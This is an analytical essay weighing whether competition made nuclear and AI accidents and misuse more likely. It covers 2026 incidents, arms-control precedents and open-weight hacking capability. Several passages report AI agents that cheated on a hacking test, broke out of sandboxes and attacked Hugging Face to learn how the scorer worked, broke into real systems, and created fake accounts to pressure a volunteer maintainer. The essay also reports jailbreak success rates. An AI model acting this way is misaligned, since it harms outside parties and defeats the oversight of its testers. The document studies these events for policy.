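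None of these failures led to an accidental nuclear explosion, let alone a war, so optimists can argue that the safeguards worked. That is a fair point about the safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. The world has gone 77 years since the first Soviet test without an accidental nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 3.8 percent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 77.

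### The attack on Hugging Face

AI had no accident comparable to Goldsboro until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by giving a test called ExploitGym to AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

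The agents found that they could use a shared store of software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents went on to join the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

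METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers by cheating. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to detect the cheating. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack didn't help them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products. In later trials, the usual ChatGPT setup made the same kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI was also not running the software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of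 trouble. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the test earlier.

| 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response don't realise what this means |
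| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the software store | Staff repair and rebuild it, then resume testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, and traces the attack to its own agents the next day |

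None of the published findings lists haste as a cause. But restarting the tests within days, before anyone had understood what the agents were doing, looks like the decision of a company in a hurry. So does leaving out the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored model uses, and companies short of chips would rather use that power for something else. The same decisions could also come from ordinary confusion in a large organisation, since the people who saw the warning in May were not the people who repaired the system in July.

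The outside investigation couldn't settle this because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine 7 to 13 July, when the agents did most of the damage, and not the weeks in which staff decided to carry on. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the working practices behind those decisions. Platformer points out that no one could have legally forced the company to publish so much detail, but this also means OpenAI chose which questions outsiders could answer.

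Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an AI going rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cools is right that people were responsible. They had a good reason for part of that decision, since a test of how dangerous a model can be is useless if the model refuses to try, but that reason doesn't justify leaving the test unmonitored.

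### Break-ins at other laboratories

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Unlike OpenAI's models, they did not break out of a sandbox, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

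People choose wrong settings whether or not they are in a hurry. Meta and Google also reported break-ins during tests. If four competing companies have similar accidents within a few months, the cause may just as well be the technology they share as the competition between them.

The incident at the UK's AISI helps a little here, because a government body has nothing to sell. In July, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that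 such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

Commercial rivalry can't have pushed AISI to cut corners as it might push OpenAI, so this sort of accident can happen without that pressure. But racing may still have contributed indirectly, because AISI may have been working to a developer's timetable and the model came from a company in the AI race.

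A developer that went slower would have had longer to find the gaps in its sandboxes before putting a more capable model inside them. Unless that extra time would have been useless, pace must matter to some extent. Some researchers think it hardly matters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, which is close to Perrow's argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise lists accidents separately from race dynamics, because complex systems can go wrong even when everyone means well.

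Incident counts don't yet help much in judging whether racing makes AI accidents more likely. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But nobody has published how many tests ran without trouble, or which tests were rushed.

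### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety commitments provide more direct evidence, because companies sometimes write down why they change them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also say publicly what it is doing, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

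OpenAI added the last condition explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. It would work if every developer adopted it, since two companies cannot each be safer than the other. But one careless developer without such a rule could lead all the others to lower their safety standards to just above its own. OpenAI did not mention using the clause in its accounts of the 2026 incidents, so the clause is evidence of how the company planned for competition, but not that competition changed what it did.

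In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. Astra therefore reached Critical before the new framework was ready, although OpenAI had tightened many of its actual safeguards by then.

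In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only if it thinks that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

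This is the clearest case in either record of a company relaxing a safety commitment and citing its rivals as the reason. Anthropic may be right that stopping unilaterally would do no good. But no accident has been traced to the change, and no investigation has found that the old policy would have stopped the tests in which Claude broke into other people's systems.

### Time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, before launching it the day before Google's conference in May 2024. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with new models, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated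 tests had made it more efficient. That is plausible, because a program can run more tests in a day than a team could in a month, but automated tests cover only the problems that someone has thought of.

In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them even when their ideas were harmful, and withdrew it within days. Some of its own testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in other tests and users in a trial liked it. The case includes a warning, a decision to overrule it, and an accident, but it doesn't clearly show that competition led to the decision. Companies want popular products partly because they have competitors, yet a monopolist also wants to please its customers.

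In 2026 companies took more time with the most dangerous models. Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from the public in April, and OpenAI slowed its release of Astra in August.

### OpenAI slows down alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down alone. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by attempting tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development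 for safety reasons. Anthropic, its closest rival, had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic time to advance.

On 20 September another research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet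 access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These pauses count against the idea that competition always overrides caution, but they were short and partial. Most research and product work continued in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and Astra was on sale by early September. OpenAI was also partly keeping a promise, because its framework committed it to halting development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards. The second escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger isolation. Either OpenAI had resumed too soon or the problem was harder than it thought, and outsiders can't tell which.

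OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and senior safety staff had been leaving. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected questions about liability. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with more customers than it can serve probably loses less by pausing, because it may be able to use some of the chips left idle to serve them.

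Competition can also improve safety practices. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups. They will also publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Perhaps neither company wanted to seem less open than the other.

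OpenAI doesn't think commercial incentives are enough to ensure caution. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it calls for collective action by the leading laboratories and for government measures that "shift incentives". It would need neither if it expected customers and investors to reward caution sufficiently. OpenAI would naturally also like its competitors to slow down when it does.

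### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the following five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6 percent, or no more than 10 percent if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, about ten times the cost of NotPetya.

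The survey shows that worry about racing is common among specialists, but it is not independent evidence that racing causes accidents. The researchers defined the risk as competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the link was already in the question. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. All the answers came before the summer of 2026, so they don't show how many of the experts have changed their minds since, or in which direction.

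### How strong the causal case is

The case that racing made accidents more likely is strong for nuclear bombers. The United States kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a Soviet surprise attack, and that fear also contributed to its decision to load them with bombs whose nuclear cores were sealed inside. At Goldsboro, keeping the core separate would have removed the danger of a nuclear explosion. The case is weaker for false alarms, because rivalry explains their potentially fatal consequences better than it explains why they happened.

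For AI, there is good evidence that competition has weakened promises, and fairly good evidence that it shortened testing before 2026. The evidence that it caused that year's break-ins is only circumstantial. Haste would explain the missing monitoring and the quick restart at OpenAI, but so would several other things. A reasonable guess is that racing made these accidents somewhat more likely by putting very capable models into inadequately secured test environments, and that some would have happened later anyway.

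The two records also point to different remedies. Most American nuclear accidents came from keeping finished weapons ready for use, so the Air Force could prevent many of them by landing its bombers, without building fewer warheads. The AI models did their damage during development and testing. A developer can take a similar precaution by disconnecting its tests from the internet, but each new model is better at getting past barriers than the model they were designed for. The speed of the race therefore probably matters more for AI accidents than it did for nuclear ones. Internal messages about why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June would be better evidence on this than another technical report, and the Alabama subpoena may still lead to their release.

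## Whether racing makes misuse more likely: how dangerous capabilities spread

Misuse, unlike an accident, depends on who besides the developer can get the technology, and rivalry can enlarge that group. A state may share a dangerous technology with an ally or sell it to a customer who would otherwise buy from a competitor, and a company may publish a model to win users. The value that makes rivals race for a technology also gives others a reason to steal or copy it.

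### How the bomb spread

States have often shared nuclear weapons technology to strengthen an enemy's enemy. The Soviet Union helped China until 1959, while both still saw the United States as their main opponent. France built Israel's reactor at Dimona when both countries were hostile to Egypt, and in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan, India's chief rival, the design of a tested bomb. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that a common enemy made this kind of help more likely.

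President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, partly as a way to win friends in the Cold War. The United States trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors to dozens of countries, and the Soviet Union soon did much the same. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Scholars disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and make sanctions more painful.

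Pakistan relied heavily on stolen nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers. From the late 1980s he sold the technology through a private network to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked at Natanz were derived from the designs he took. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

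Cold War rivalry had protected Pakistan's programme. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and presidents kept certifying until 1990, by which time the Soviet troops had left. Without that rivalry, Pakistan would surely still have tried to build a bomb because of India, but it would have faced more American pressure.

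Companies competing for reactor sales also offered technology that could help buyers make nuclear weapons. In 1975 West Germany won a large contract in Brazil by including enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology, which the US government did not let American companies sell. France agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but American pressure ended both deals. By 1978 the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, had adopted common export rules, so when one country refused a dangerous sale, a competitor was less likely to make it instead.

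### Why only ten states built it

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have built them, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs. Having a design was never enough to build a bomb. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network, but had produced no bomb material when it gave up its program in December 2003.

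Rivalry between the superpowers also limited the number of nuclear states. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and when South Korea and Taiwan started secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, the United States used their dependence on it to stop them. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, so they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during their arms race.

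Hacking with AI has no obstacle like the enrichment plant. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters fit on a single server with eight H100 chips, which people can rent by the hour. Someone who wants to make a pathogen, however, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

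AI can also spread through distillation or stolen weights, and the theft of EternalBlue showed how quickly others can start using a secret tool. But publication is the easiest route, because people can download an open-weight model without breaking any rules.

### How far open-weight models trail

Hacking is the dangerous ability that testers have measured best. To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, they find the closed model that performs most like an open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Newer estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on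 cyber*, published by Epoch AI, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published in November 2026 | About 5 months |

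The estimates agree fairly well, but they vary with the test used. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum comparison of general ability, found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

Even if open models stay the same distance behind the frontier, the danger grows, because the models anyone can download improve as fast as the frontier does. In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Closed models had advanced further by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero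 Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run.

Moonshot had tried to limit its model's hacking ability by removing hacking-related data from training while keeping general coding skills, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. The model might have been even better at hacking without this step, but its results suggest that removing such data isn't enough to make a model bad at hacking if it remains good at programming.

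### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, ban customers, strengthen the safeguards after an attack or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but only because of training stored in those weights, so anyone who can change them can undo it. The developer can't delete the copies and usually doesn't know who has them.

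CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists misuse when nobody has tampered with it. The testers made 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. With only ten tasks, though, a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6 percent chance of accepting them all. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied much more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

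Other testers found a similar contrast. The non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek, public jailbreaks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 95 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests suggest that some Chinese safeguards have improved since, though the tests differed.

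A model's safeguards and its ability to carry out cyberattacks need separate tests. In July the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but it wasn't very good at them. It didn't take full control of the target in any of 41 browser tasks, while the best American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, did so in 20 on average.

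*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and its result covers only the techniques it tried. Other techniques have gotten past Claude's safeguards, including those used by the Chinese hackers whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Still, Anthropic could close those hackers' accounts, while Z.ai cannot cut off people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

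### What hackers did with AI in 2026

Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, according to researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm (Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026)). They said hackers liked DeepSeek because it was capable, cheap and relatively permissive, but also used ChatGPT and Claude when those worked better (BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026)). In one case, an AI agent using DeepSeek targeted more than 460 systems. TeamT5 counted attacks whether or not they succeeded, and the groups may have been growing for other reasons.

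Criminals have used the same approach. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a thief who used a group of AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3, an open model, study repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took at most two days, but setting up the experiment had cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Recent attacks also needed a further, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired.

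October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people called it "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had changed after its release. He largely stands by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admits he is nervous. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because many of them mean someone found a flaw in time to repair it.

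### The Binance theft

At the end of October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied the accusation. According to Binance's account, reported in The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), the operation may have begun in June. In September a fake recruiter held video interviews and sent out a programming exercise containing malware that security software didn't detect. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's AI tools while obtaining a credential for installing software on its systems. They later used that access to steal the funds.

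Experts disagree about how much AI mattered. Some told Bloomberg that the hackers may have used AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, though nobody has confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, thinks the only new step was using the victim's own AI tool. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

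Both could be right, since hackers can use AI for work they could have done without it. Binance's records show what reached its network, but probably not how the attackers wrote their messages. Segal has the better case on whether AI was necessary, because the FBI says the same group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when AI models were much weaker. Binance lost roughly as much as North Korea had stolen in the previous six years combined, but the size of the loss depended on how much money the stolen access could move, so it is little evidence of what tools the hackers used.

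If an AI race contributed to the theft, it may have done so by pushing Binance to adopt AI too quickly. Companies in a hurry sometimes give AI access to sensitive systems before working out how an intruder could exploit that access. There is no public evidence that this happened at Binance.

### How much of this is due to racing

Competition influenced the release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented it as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos and argued that small security teams should have such tools too. Competition hasn't removed all restraint, though. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing, and China has since proposed export controls on AI hacking tools.

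The number of competitors also matters, because a single release is enough to spread a dangerous ability. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish powerful models. If each had a 30 percent chance of publishing a model with a particular dangerous ability in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 92 percent. Khan's network also needed only one source, but its customers still had to produce the bomb material.

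Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents in July (Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated that a hacking task that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved reliably cost $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude at the developers' advertised prices. A hospital in a poor country can check its software at the lower price without applying to an American company for access, but criminals can use the model at the same price.

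Much of the misuse would have happened anyway, since North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency and Chinese intelligence was breaking into foreign networks long before either had useful AI. The added volume of misuse is easier to attribute to the race, because developers make their models cheap and downloadable largely to compete with one another. But hackers would have had some AI even without a race, and a single company selling access to a closed model would also have had trouble telling attackers from defenders.

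Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on access won't stop hostile users and that governments should spend more on resilience. In Chen and LaMattina's *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, she expected open models to match Mythos within nine months to a year. They did so sooner, which strengthens her case for resilience. But a delay of several months still helps a software maker that repairs flaws within weeks.

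A slower pace would have given defenders more time only if the companies publishing weights had slowed down too. Suppose open models trail closed ones by five months. If everyone worked at half speed, today's best closed abilities would take ten months to become downloadable, while software makers could keep making repairs at their usual speed. If only the closed developers slowed to half speed, open models would catch up with closed ones after ten months and defenders would lose their head start, unless the open developers depended heavily on copying closed models. So competition among companies that keep their weights private can help preserve the head start, but competition to publish weights shortens it. Software makers can also gain time by keeping repairs private until they are ready to install, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

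## What rivals have agreed and what can be verified

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so people who want a slower race usually want rivals to agree to slow down together. Nuclear rivals did reach agreements, but slowly. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war almost 18 years after Hiroshima, and it didn't limit any weapons.

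### Four nuclear precedents

The United States had proposed a far more ambitious plan in June 1946, when it had about nine bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, wanted an international authority to own or control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. The plan drew on a report by American officials and scientists who doubted that inspection alone would work. If countries could own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge each owner's intentions, whereas any national plant would be a violation if only the authority could own them. Baruch also insisted that no state could use its veto to escape punishment.

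The Soviet Union refused. The plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, while Soviet physicists had to stop developing their own. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to build bombs. Moscow wanted to destroy the bombs first and arrange the controls later, which Washington also rejected. A cap on AI training would have a similar drawback for China today, because it would preserve an American lead.

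The 1963 hotline was much easier to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, so the two governments linked their capitals directly by teleprinter. The hotline placed no limits on either side, so they only had to verify that the line worked, and operators tested it every hour. It cost very little, and neither side gave up any advantage. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the superpowers used it to explain fleet movements that might otherwise have looked like preparations to join the fighting.

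The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits which states may have nuclear weapons, but not how many weapons those states may have. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material that other members declare, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Those members accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1968, and gave up little by doing so because the treaty left their own arsenals uninspected. France and China, the other two recognised nuclear powers, joined only in 1992.

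For decades the inspectors looked almost entirely at declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. A 1997 protocol gives them wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but only in countries that accept it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and, for 13 years, monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. They could X-ray containers leaving the Soviet factory, because a permitted missile had a first stage much like that of a banned one. The complete ban made checking easier, because even one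 missile was a violation.

Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the treaty partly because American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and partly because the arms race was straining the Soviet economy. The United States had asked for inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the demand once the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it, because American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

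The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see enough to help their own side attack it. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because someone who can read a laboratory's training code can also copy it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint statement by American and Chinese presidents on AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. Perry World House points out that governments have made no formal commitment to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The 2024 promise may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war.

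In September 2026, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under the current trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
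|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

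The September accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the ordinary term. It also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

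The US and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence. That account records no agreement about armed forces.

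Bessent also described the promise more narrowly, as one about "major" military operations. Since 1980, the US Navy has had guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. A rule about any military decision would forbid using them that way, but a rule about major operations would forbid almost nothing that either country is known to do now. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

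It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents discussed AI there, and The Korea Times reported that Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue, and neither government is known to have announced one by 5 December. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

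### An alert channel without a definition of an alert

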